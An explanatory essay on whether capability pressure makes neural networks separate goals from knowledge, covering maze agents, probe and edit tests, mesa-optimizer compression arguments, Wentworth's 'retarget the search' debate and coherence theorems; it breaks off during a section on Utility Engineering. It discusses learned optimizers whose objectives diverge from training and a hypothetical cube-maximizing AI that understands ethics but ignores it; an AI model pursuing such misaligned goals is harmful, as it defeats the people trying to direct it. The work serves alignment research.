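# Does capability pressure lead neural networks to separate their goals from their knowledge?

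## What it means for a network to keep its goal apart from its knowledge

People often picture advanced AI as an agent with three parts: knowledge about the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal that the plans serve. Engineers can build such an agent by hand, but today's most capable AI systems are large neural networks that developers trained to perform well on text, code, games and other tasks, without deciding what parts the networks would have inside. It is an open question in AI safety whether the pressure to be good at many things pushes a network towards the three-part structure anyway.

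The question matters largely because of the claim that an AI could understand human values as well as any person, or better, and still not act on them. *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical machine that acts only to produce tiny titanium cubes. Such a machine could ace a written ethics exam and still always choose the option that yields the most cubes.

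The claim that a network keeps its goal apart from its knowledge is easiest to picture if the two are separate parts. Facts about human values then belong to the knowledge, and further learning improves the knowledge without changing the goal. The claim is harder to picture if the same parts of the network handle both, though it is not obviously false in that case. Understanding of human values, at least, seems to come early. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current models have to learn what people mean by words like "honesty" at the very start of training, but it grants that a system can know such concepts without being motivated by them.

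Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, calls the three-part picture "clean". A clean system has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", and training could redirect the whole system by rewriting the slot. In a "messy" system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a kludge of heuristics, impulses and desires that switch on in particular situations, and the goals are hard to separate from the abilities. Carlsmith thinks it is very much an open question which kind of system trained networks resemble, and says the distinction isn't fully clear even to him. Clarifying it requires some basic machine learning and an example small enough to check by hand.

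### Networks, policies and rewards

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It turns one list of numbers (such as the pixels of an image or a coded piece of text) into another (such as a score for each possible move or next word). It does this in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the results on. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the network's score on its task. The programmer chooses this score and the arrangement of layers, but researchers have to find out afterwards what the layers compute.

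Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes its situation (its state), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy may be a plain lookup table or may involve an explicit search, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, so the term doesn't specify how the agent chooses its actions. Some policies also take a description of the goal as input. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's book-length overview, writes such a goal-conditioned policy as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given state s and goal g.

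Reinforcement learning methods fall into two families. A model-based agent learns what each action leads to and what reward it brings, and computes values from that knowledge. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the standard formula:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best available action plus γ times the value of wherever that action leads, where γ is below 1. An agent that uses this formula has a world model, an objective and a planner. The world model is P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, which is the information needed to predict what follows from an action. The objective is the reward R, which ranks outcomes and so determines what the agent pursues. The planner applies the formula repeatedly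 until the values settle, then picks the best action. One can change R without changing P.

A model-free agent never estimates P or R. It keeps a running estimate of V and corrects it after every step by a fraction α of the surprise:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

After many corrections, the number stored for a state reflects both where the reward was and how the states connect, and that number alone isn't enough to separate the two.

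### A maze and two agents

One example is an agent in a ten-by-ten maze with walls between some of the squares. From each square, the agent can try to move up, down, left or right. One square is the goal.

The map agent holds a map, which lists where each move leads from each square, and a note of the goal square. It also has a search procedure that numbers squares by how many moves they are from the goal, starting with 0 at the goal and working outward until it reaches the agent's square. The agent then steps to a neighbour with a lower number.

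The table agent stores one move for each square and nothing else. It has no map or record of the goal, and it does not search. Trial and error filled in the table until every route ended at the goal.

The two agents can behave identically as long as the goal stays in place. If the goal moves, the map agent only has to change its note, and it can keep the same map and search procedure. How much of the table has to change depends on the maze. If there are no inner walls and the goal moves from one corner to the opposite corner, all 100 entries are wrong. In a maze without loops, only the squares on the route between the old goal and the new one need new entries, but the table doesn't show which squares those are. Finding them requires either a map or another round of trial and error. Similarly, a new wall requires a local correction to the map but an unknown number of changes to the table.

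Russek and colleagues describe tests of both kinds, modelled on the rat experiments of the psychologist Edward Tolman, and stress that the difference is categorical rather than one of learning speed. Once a model-based agent learns of the change it chooses correctly from anywhere in the maze, with no retraining. A model-free agent generally has to travel from the test square to the changed spot before its stored values catch up. (The flexibility has a price, since the map agent searches before it moves and the table agent only looks something up.)

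The map agent is a factored agent, meaning that its world model, planner and objective are separate parts, each replaceable without changing the others. The table agent has no such parts.

Some agents fall in between, storing the goal separately but mixing knowledge with habits. The successor representation, for example, keeps a record M of how often the agent can expect to visit every other square after making a given move from a given square. The value of a move is then Σ M(s, s′, a) R(s′), where R(s′) is the reward at square s′, so the agent can be given a new goal by changing only R. But M records where the agent goes given its present habits, so it mixes the layout of the maze with the policy. Russek and colleagues explain that the design in its original form copes with a moved reward but fails at many tasks that involve a blocked passage. Habits can also affect how fast the agent learns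 when only the reward is new. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, let simulated agents of this type explore a ten-by-ten grid for 50 trials without reward, then put a reward at the goal. Agents whose exploration had led to the future goal learned faster than agents that had wandered at random or headed for the wrong place.

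### Four grades of separation

With a hand-built agent, one can look at the design. With a trained network one cannot, and the training method does not settle the matter either, because "model-free" describes how the training ran and leaves open what it produced. Researchers have reported map-like representations in navigation networks that came out of model-free training. What they can do is run tests, and different tests bear on separations of different strength. For any piece of information, such as the layout of the maze or the location of the goal, there are four grades:

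1. Computable: someone can calculate the information from the agent's behaviour.
2. Readable: someone can read it from the network's activations.
3. Editable: someone can change it inside the network without disturbing the rest.
4. Replaceable: a part of the network accepts arbitrary new contents, and the system then pursues them competently.

A part that holds the goal and reaches grade 4 is a goal slot in the full sense. Different pieces of information in one network can have different grades. Reaching a high grade usually means reaching the lower ones too, since an agent that competently pursues whatever goes into its goal slot also reveals the goal through its behaviour. Reaching one grade does not guarantee reaching the next.

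The table agent shows that information can be computable without being readable. An observer can work out the agent's goal by following its routes from a few starting squares, because they all end in the same place. Yet the agent consults only one entry at a time, and an entry such as "left" does not contain the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that knowledge of the environment is computable in this sense from the behavior of an agent that achieves a wide range of multi-step goals reasonably well. They offer the agent either-or goals, infer from its choice which half it is more likely to achieve, and estimate the probabilities in P from enough such choices. Because the proof holds for any architecture, it does not establish whether the network contains the information in a form that someone could read. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025),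 in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, have a similar worry about inferring models from good performance. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and they find it unhelpful to call that a model of the game.

The usual test for grade 2 is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. Li and colleagues warn that a probe may succeed because the property was already just as readable in the input. One control is to run the same probe on an untrained network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that the probe fails on the untrained version of a network that had learned the board game Othello.

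Even a clean probe reading does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose the table agent also has a memory cell that records the goal square, but no other part of the agent uses that cell. A probe can read the goal perfectly from the cell, yet overwriting it does not change what the agent does. Li and colleagues describe the general case, in which one portion of the activations contains a world model but the later layers take their input only from the other portion. Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by changing activations or weights and observing the effect.

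Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the gap matters in practice. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text versions of grid mazes. A small non-linear probe of the model's activations identified the contents of about 70% of cells, and the probe's best guess for the goal's location was on average less than two squares off, even in the largest grids. When the researchers altered activations at a single layer, in the positions where the probes had worked, the model's moves did not change. Altering all layers at once at certain other positions did have an effect. The experiments were preliminary, and a null result at one layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since a network may keep several copies of it. But they do show that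 researchers can't rely on a successful probe to locate where to make an edit.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured a related gap, for truth rather than goals, between what a probe can detect in a model and what affects the model's answers. They took a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's activations down into thousands of simpler features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features only on the probe's list flipped 6% and mostly shifted the probe's reading, while deleting random features flipped 1%.

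Grade 3 requires an edit to change the goal while leaving unrelated information intact, because a crude edit can change behaviour by breaking something. An agent can meet this requirement and still fall well short of grade 4. For example, the table agent could have two tables, one for each of two goals, and a switch between them. Flipping the switch changes the goal and disturbs nothing else, but it can't send the agent to a third square. Each extra table adds only one goal, and a table for each of the 100 squares would take 10,000 entries in total. "Arbitrary" in grade 4 therefore has to include goals for which the agent has no stored answers. The agent must also pursue the new goal competently. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a similar standard for networks that simulate an environment. An edit has to start the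 intended course of events, not just change an immediate readout, and its effect has to be distinguishable from the effects of random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay near the top-right corner. The researchers found 11 groups of activations that tracked the cheese. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768 at that layer, often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. A probe alone could not have shown that these activations affect where the network goes. But the 11 groups also carried a little other information. When the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze, the network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different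 place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Raising an activation also worked less well the further the target lay from the route to the top-right corner, and moving the actual cheese steered the network better than any edit they tried. On the scale above, the cheese location comes close to grade 3 and reaches grade 4 only for some squares.

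## The argument that general problem-solving favours a reusable planner

Someone designed the map agent to have a separate planner. The best-known argument that training could produce one without a designer is based on length. A system that has to act well in many situations can store what to do in each one or store a method for working that out, and the method may be much shorter. If training favours short solutions, it should favour the method.

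*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) makes this argument about mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that search through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective they explicitly contain. A mesa-optimizer is a compressed version of the policy it follows, because its weights only have to contain a way of finding good actions, not the actions themselves.

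How much a reusable planner saves depends on the task. Simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, so a planner would add nothing. Chess has far too many positions to list, but a single method (looking ahead, using rules of thumb to decide where to look) works in all of them. If the task is to memorise random labels, there is no shorter method than storing each one.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system trained to output a path through a single maze could learn to solve any maze, if the preference for short programs is strong enough. A list of moves gets longer as the maze grows, while a general path-finding program stays the same length. The maze would have to be large, however. A simple search procedure takes perhaps 300 characters of ordinary code, or 2,400 bits, and a move in one of four directions takes 2 bits, so the program is shorter than the list only if the route is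 longer than 1,200 moves. A route through a ten-by-ten maze needs at most 99.

Variety is a second reason to expect planners. The work of finding good actions can happen during training, which tunes the system's habits in advance, or inside the trained system, which plans when it meets a situation. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, one for each halving of the set of remaining options. Suppose training has P bits to spend, and building a planner that does x bits of work in any situation costs f(x) of them. The rest goes into habits. If there are N situations and each calls for a completely different policy, training has to divide the work on habits among them, but the planner can apply all x bits to whichever situation comes up. The total for each situation is

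(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training ends up with the x that makes this total largest. As an illustration, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 2 situations, the best x is 1 and habits do almost all the work. With 100 situations, the best x is 50 and habits contribute another 75 bits. From 200 situations onwards, everything goes into the planner.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important assumption is probably that the situations have nothing in common. If one habit works in many situations, the effective N is much smaller than the number of situations a system encounters.

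### Counting bits in the maze

The ten-by-ten maze allows a rough estimate of how many goals it takes before a map and planner need less storage than a separate policy for each goal. The map agent's map is a table with 400 entries, one for each of four moves from each of 100 squares. Each entry specifies one of 100 squares, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so the map takes about 2,660 bits. A stored policy takes 200 bits, 2 for each of the 100 squares, but it works for only one goal. The map alone is therefore shorter than the stored policies when there are at least 14 goals. If the planner adds another 2,400 bits, the threshold rises to 26 goals.

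| Number of goals | Stored policies | Map alone | Map and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 bits | 2,660 bits | 5,060 bits |
| 14 | 2,800 bits | 2,660 bits | 5,060 bits |
| 26 | 5,200 bits | 2,660 bits | 5,060 bits |
| 100 | 20,000 bits | 2,660 bits | 5,060 bits |

The count is crude, because there are shorter ways to write both the map and the policies. In a grid, a move either leads to the next square or hits a wall, so the map only needs to record which of the 180 boundaries between neighbouring squares have walls. This record takes 180 bits, less than a single stored policy, and the agent also needs a few lines about how grids work. The planner then makes up nearly all of the map agent's length, and the map and planner together are shorter than the stored policies from roughly 14 goals on.

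The policies can shrink even more. If the maze has no inner walls, one rule (move to the goal's column, then to its row) covers all 100 goals. If it has inner walls but no loops, the table for one goal already contains the whole map, because its 99 moves run along all 99 passages. A short program can turn it into the table for any other goal by following the old table from the new goal to the old one and reversing each move on the way. Both rules take the goal as an input, as the map agent does, but neither compares alternative plans. So pressure for brevity across many goals supports a separate goal input more clearly than it supports search. (The count also ignores how long a planner takes to run, which is the basis of a separate objection.)

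### Search that accepts many goals

Where the argument from compression works, it gives a reason to expect a planner, but a planner for one fixed goal could have that goal built into every part. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that the planner is likely to accept many goals.

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. It is retargetable because anyone can redirect it by giving it a different goal. It doesn't have to solve every problem, and it is only one part of problem-solving, which also includes gathering information, updating a model of the world and carrying out plans. Humans seem to have something like it. Wentworth's example is Benito, whose job over a couple of years included finding housing for 13 people at two days'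 notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and dealing with neighbours' complaints at a party. Benito did most of these things only once, and did them decently.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition is too broad because it seems to include a standard formula for fitting a line to data. That breadth makes Wentworth's conclusion easier to reach, but it also means a network could satisfy the definition without comparing plans.

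Wentworth wrote the post partly because many people took "search" to mean generating complete plans and testing each one. This is hopeless in a maze, where there are about a trillion sequences of 20 moves. A person planning a trip to the grocery store instead notices which constraints matter most, solves small problems and fills in details, without ever comparing complete plans. If the calendar is tight and there are plenty of shops, the person looks for a free hour first and picks a shop later. Frozen food has to go home quickly, so the free hour should come just before going home. Ordinary route-finding programs also work on parts of the problem. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, they find routes to places in between.

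Efficient search needs heuristics, meaning rules of thumb about where to look first. A heuristic for mazes is no help in moderating an online debate, but Wentworth gives two reasons why a planner that relies on heuristics can still be very general.

First, there are general methods for producing heuristics. The best understood is problem relaxation, which means ignoring some of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the answer as a guide to the original problem. In a maze, one can ignore the walls, so that a square three columns and four rows from the goal is seven moves away. The real route may be longer but can't be shorter. The search method A* adds this estimate for each square to the number of moves made to reach it, and explores the square with the lowest total next. The same method of estimating works for any goal square, so the agent doesn't have to store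 a new heuristic when the goal moves.

Leon Lang pointed out in the comments that "relax the problem" may not be a clear instruction, because it requires knowing how to break the problem into constraints. The way to do this is obvious in a maze. In other problems, deciding which constraints to ignore could be much of the difficulty, and Wentworth doesn't explain how a network would learn to do it.

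The second reason is that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For someone short of time, it helps to find a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. Wentworth suggests this happens because an environment imposes the same constraints (physical laws, human laws, limited money) on everything anyone does in it, and the same few constraints tend to be the bottleneck for very different goals. Suppose a wall with a single gap divides the maze into two halves of 50 squares. The gap is in the same place whatever the goal, so "go to the gap" is good advice for the 5,000 of the 9,900 possible pairs of start and goal that lie on opposite sides of the wall.

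Wentworth uses a further argument, based on recursion, to explain why the search would take its goal as an input. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to first plan a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. That is the same kind of problem with a different destination, so a search procedure that can only look for Seattle can't solve it. The designer or the training process could add separate procedures for Sacramento and Portland, but one procedure that accepts any destination is shorter. So even a system with a single final goal has a use for a search that accepts many goals, because its subproblems have different goals.

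Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that the world also creates pressure in this direction. Agents often face new situations where memorised answers can't help and failure may be fatal. Wentworth agreed that the post had missed this point, which is useful because it doesn't depend on any preference for short programs.

### Does training favour short programs?

The rest of the argument depends on training favouring policies that need fewer weights. Wentworth expects this because such a policy leaves more weights free to take any value, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to land on one of them. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights with ten possible values each. A policy that fixes 600 weights leaves 400 free, so 10⁴⁰⁰ settings implement it, compared with only 10¹⁰⁰ for a policy that fixes 900.

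Ivan Vendrov, in another comment on the post, called the compression argument wrong for current methods. Vendrov said that large networks generalise because training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, finds solutions with a small sum of squared weights. Such a solution can still need a long description. For example, a network with a million weights of 0.01 has the same sum of squares as one with a million weights that are each 0.01 or −0.01 at random, but the first can be described in a sentence and the second takes a million bits.

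Vendrov also argued that if so many weights were free, it should be possible to train a copy of the language model GPT-3 with 10 to 100 times fewer of them, whereas in practice performance fell sharply after a reduction of about two times. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the directions free would already be a lot, and that a free direction usually combines many weights, so there may be no individual weight to delete. (Far smaller models have since overtaken GPT-3, but partly because of more and better training data, so they don't settle the matter.)

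Bushnaq also suggested that having small weights might be nearly equivalent to having a short description. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence would be a crux and asked to see the mathematics, which Bushnaq then sketched. A trained network is surrounded by a region of weight settings that perform about as well. This region is larger if the network computes fewer independent features, and a penalty on passing information around the network should lead to fewer features. Bushnaq thought this sounded like a measure of complexity but was not sure it was the same as program length. Vendrov had already come to think internal search more likely because of the point about general methods for producing heuristics.

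Hubinger and colleagues are cautious about this step too. They find it plausible that a process that picked the shortest source code would produce a planner, but less clear that real training methods would. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes the weights in small steps that each have to improve performance, and a partly built planner may not improve it. They also point out that training sets each weight directly, so it avoids the bottleneck evolution faced in fitting the instructions for building a brain into DNA.

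A planner that is short as a program can be long as a network. A program contains the steps of a search once and repeats them as often as necessary, but a network that passes its input through a fixed series of different layers needs a new copy of the steps for every round. Suppose each round of the maze search takes 2,400 bits. With seven rounds, the map and planner take about 19,500 bits, compared with 20,000 for a stored policy for every square. With eight rounds they take more than the stored policy, and the map agent may need 99 rounds. (A cleverer method could use fewer rounds, though each would do more.) Vendrov made the related point that recursion should favour planners only in recurrent networks, which feed their results back through the same weights. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, don't do this within a single pass. But a language model that writes out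 its reasoning uses the same weights again for each new word, which is a kind of loop. This objection is therefore weaker for today's models than it was in 2022.

### Retargeting the search

If networks do develop a retargetable search, researchers might be able to directly change what the networks pursue. Another 2022 post by Wentworth, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this idea "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the AI develops a general-purpose search and an internal concept of something its developers would want it to aim for, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). The second assumption would follow from some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of mind arrive at about the same concepts. If both assumptions hold, researchers with good enough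 tools for reading networks could find the concept and the search, then set the search's goal input to the concept.

This would remove the inner alignment problem, which is making the objective a system learns match the one its developers trained it on. Developers would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in the AI's own concepts than "human values", and expects developers would have to repeat the edit as training went on. He also says the method doesn't seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Either assumption could fail, but a system without a retargetable search might also be less dangerous.

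The proposal requires that someone could point the search at the AI's concept of human values and that the system would then pursue those values competently. This is grade 4 on the scale above, and it is stronger than the claim that an AI could understand human values without caring about them.

### Would the heuristics transfer to a new goal?

In the comments on the proposal, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the systems people care about would contain a retargetable search. He thought this was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by fairly weak arguments. He expected most of the work to be in coming up with good plans, not choosing between them. If so, a new goal would also need new heuristics. Wentworth replied by pointing to problem relaxation and to heuristics that depend on the environment rather than the goal.

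Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, a larger system formulates subgoals and hands them to a search routine. In the other, the whole system is a search directed at a single objective. Shah asked why training would not fill the second kind of system with heuristics specific to its objective, if these made the search more efficient. This objection is serious because, in the maze, an agent with only one goal could store the exact number of moves to it from every square, and no general heuristic would guide the search as well. The stored numbers would become useless if the goal moved.

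Wentworth replied that the first design was roughly the one to expect, with much of the subgoal-setting done inside the search. The heuristics would come from a general method or from a standard library that serves every goal. Shah asked what retargeting would mean in that case, since some part of the system must decide from moment to moment what to search for. Shah also asked why training had not already replaced that part with a fixed concept of reward, if replacing it with a fixed goal would do no harm. Wentworth answered that the search has to keep accepting new goals because it calls itself on subproblems, and that the edit should fix only the goal of the outermost call. Shah accepted this as a plausible design, saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, and said that the original objection had mainly missed recursion. But Shah still expected real systems to be much more tuned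 to the domains they trained on, with search playing a minor role.

In his reply, Wentworth explains why a network with one final goal might have a search that accepts other goals, but he does not establish that the final goal enters the search in the same way as the subgoals. A maze network might have a routine that finds a path to any square, while its tendency to head for cheese comes from habits spread across the rest of the network. Editing the routine's input would then redirect the agent only until those habits supplied the next subgoal.

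Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with a full understanding of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, but that the resulting person would pursue their one target single-mindedly. He thought this would make them quite unlike a normal human, because most people act on stored answers most of the time.

Another commenter in the thread used the chess program Stockfish to argue that goal-specific heuristics can't be avoided. Stockfish combines a retargetable search with tables of solved endgames and specialised rules for judging whether a move helps to win. If someone retargeted the search to maximise Stockfish's number of pawns, the tables and rules would be no use, and finding equally good replacements might take a whole new round of learning. Wentworth replied that such specialised systems would not be general AI,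 and that general AI poses most of the risk. The commenter did not think generality removed the problem, because humans are general, yet they find it much easier to pursue status than to build large cubes of iron. A retargeted AI might likewise pursue human values, but badly enough to lose out to AIs that nobody had retargeted. Someone else was less worried because they did not expect that much competition.

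Stockfish is an extreme case, since it has only ever had one final goal. A system that has pursued thousands of goals is less likely to specialise in any of them, though it could still be poor at goals unlike those it trained on. The disagreement can be tested by giving a planner a new goal in the same environment. If its heuristics are mostly about the environment, it should pursue the new goal nearly as well as the old one. It should still pursue the new goal if they are mostly about the old one, but do much worse.

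## Whether pressure toward consistent choices creates a stored objective

The compression argument explains why a network might contain a planner, but not where the planner's final goal would come from. An older argument, usually called the coherence argument, addresses the objective. It starts from the observation that inconsistent choices waste resources. If training or competition weeds out waste, the surviving agents will choose consistently. An agent that chooses consistently enough behaves as if it gave every outcome a number and aimed for the highest average.

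### The money pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* introduces the argument with circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a lamp to a chair, a chair to a clock, and a clock to a lamp, and will pay 1 to swap any of these items for the one it prefers. It starts with the chair and 10 in cash. A trader offers it the lamp, then the clock, then the chair, and it accepts each time, so it ends up with the chair again and only 7 in cash. After ten trades it has the lamp and no cash, although it could have stopped after the first trade with the lamp and 9. Philosophers call this a money pump. They call the agent's strategy dominated, because another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

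The same pressure can exist without a trader. If the training score depends on what the agent ends up with, a policy that spends resources to return to its starting point scores lower than one that stays put.

An agent without circular preferences, which can also compare any two goods, has a ranking, such as 3 for the lamp, 2 for the chair and 1 for the clock. A ranking isn't enough to predict how the agent will gamble, because it doesn't show how much better the lamp is. The expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern deals with gambles, or lotteries. Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists its four axioms, which in plain words are:

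- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse than Y.

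An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The values of U come from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting the chair for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the lamp and a 30% chance of the clock. If U is 1 for the lamp and 0 for the clock, it must be 0.7 for the chair. A lottery with equal chances of the lamp and the clock has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent must prefer the chair to that lottery.

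The theorem is about an agent's choices and assumes nothing about its internal workings, so U might exist only in an observer's description of those choices.

### Two objections to the argument

Thornley objects that the theorem shows only that satisfying the axioms is equivalent to maximising expected utility. It doesn't mention money pumps or dominated strategies, so someone still has to show that an agent that violates an axiom will lose out. Thornley thinks this claim is false for the completeness axiom. A person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might have no preference, and might still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. This person can't be indifferent between the egg and the album, because then they would prefer the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

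An agent with a preferential gap could lose a dollar by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices. Such an agent is safe from money pumps of this kind, yet no utility function describes it. The most careful money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness, so they don't apply to this agent either. The policy requires the agent to remember what it turned down, and it doesn't protect the agent with the lamp, the chair and the clock, whose preferences are circular.

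Rohin Shah's objection, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), applies even to agents that satisfy every axiom. For any policy whatever, one can write down a utility function over histories (everything that has happened so far) and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent that spent all its cash trading in circles is a perfect maximiser of this function. Its first history is "has the chair and 10 in cash, and a trader offers the lamp for 1". It accepts, so accepting scores 1 and refusing scores 0. The other nine trades are scored the same way, so the agent scores 10 out of 10.

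The money pump counts as a loss only if utility depends on something narrower, such as the goods and cash the agent ends up with. The theorem doesn't impose that restriction, but training might, because a preference for circular trades gets no reward if developers score only final results. That assumption is reasonable for many kinds of training, but most of the pressure to pursue outcomes then comes from the scoring, and the theorem adds little.

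### Forces towards tidier goals

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) accepts that consistency rules out no behaviour but argues that it can make some behaviour more likely. In one of Grace's examples, an assistant bot offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and can't use the morning classes. An observer could still call the bot consistent by saying that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if the bot contains preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then the bot, or whoever built it, has a reason to change it.

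Grace expects such changes to be small. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start preferring one elaborate sequence of trades. It then wastes less, so it more effectively pursues what it already roughly wanted.

Grace doesn't know how strong this force is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* covers the same dispute. In a later exchange, Shah agreed that the argument explains how a system with weak goals could develop strong ones, but thought the step from intelligence to having any goals at all was less secure. This limits what the argument can show about stored objectives, because the force acts on preferences the system already has.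 It might make the system's trade-offs between conflicting motives more consistent, but each motive could adjust separately without the system forming a central ranking.

Richard Ngo gives a different reason to expect simple goals. Ngo thinks more intelligent AIs will compress their representations more, and that this pressure will apply to goals as well as concepts. Simple goals would then replace complicated ones, and the simplest might amount to filling the world with copies of some small pattern. A goal like that would be easy to store in one place.

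Critics replied that more intelligent creatures also represent more things, so a dog has more complex goals than a paramecium. They also asked why compressing an agent's knowledge should simplify its goals. In the map agent, for example, making the map more compact does not change the note of the goal square. Ngo answers that goals and beliefs are not fully distinct. In humans, wanting something often seems roughly equivalent to a deep-rooted belief that it would be good. The argument is therefore awkward support for a factored agent, because Ngo expects goals to become simpler partly because they are not cleanly separate from knowledge.

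### A consistent lookup table

Even if all these pressures worked, they would only make an agent's choices consistent, and an agent can choose consistently without storing an objective. For example, an agent might choose between goods by looking up each pair in a table with three entries. It takes the lamp over the chair, the chair over the clock, and the lamp over the clock. No trader can drain its money by leading it through a cycle of trades. Utilities of 3 for the lamp, 2 for the chair and 1 for the clock describe its choices perfectly, but that ranking isn't written anywhere in the table.

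To make the agent like the clock best, someone would have to change one number in a stored ranking or two entries in the table. Changing only the lamp-or-clock entry would produce the circular preferences from the money pump. With 500 goods, the table has 124,750 entries, and moving the last good to first place means changing 499 of them. Researchers could test a trained network by editing one preference. If the related ones change to match, the network probably computes them from something shared.

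*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, another of Shah's posts, compares two tic-tac-toe players that parallel the two maze agents. One looks ahead, and the other looks up its moves in a table. They play identically under the normal rules, but if the rules change so that three in a row loses, only the player that looks ahead adapts.

Consistent preferences can be stored in fewer bits than arbitrary ones. Recording an arbitrary preference between each pair of 500 goods takes 124,750 bits, but if the preferences form a ranking, a list of ranks takes about 4,500. Consistency therefore leads to a stored objective only if the compression argument holds, including its doubtful assumption that training favours short solutions. Even then, a network might work out each outcome's rank from facts it already represents, such as how many people the outcome would help, without storing a separate list.

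Behaviour can also fit more than one objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a tennis player who always wins quickly, whose goal could be to win the match or to win it in less than a certain number of minutes. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from behaviour or a network's internal states. That seems too strong for simple cases. Overwriting the map agent's note and watching where it goes is informative even if several descriptions of its goal remain possible.

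### Are more capable language models more consistent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models chose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The researchers repeated most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

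P(choose x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

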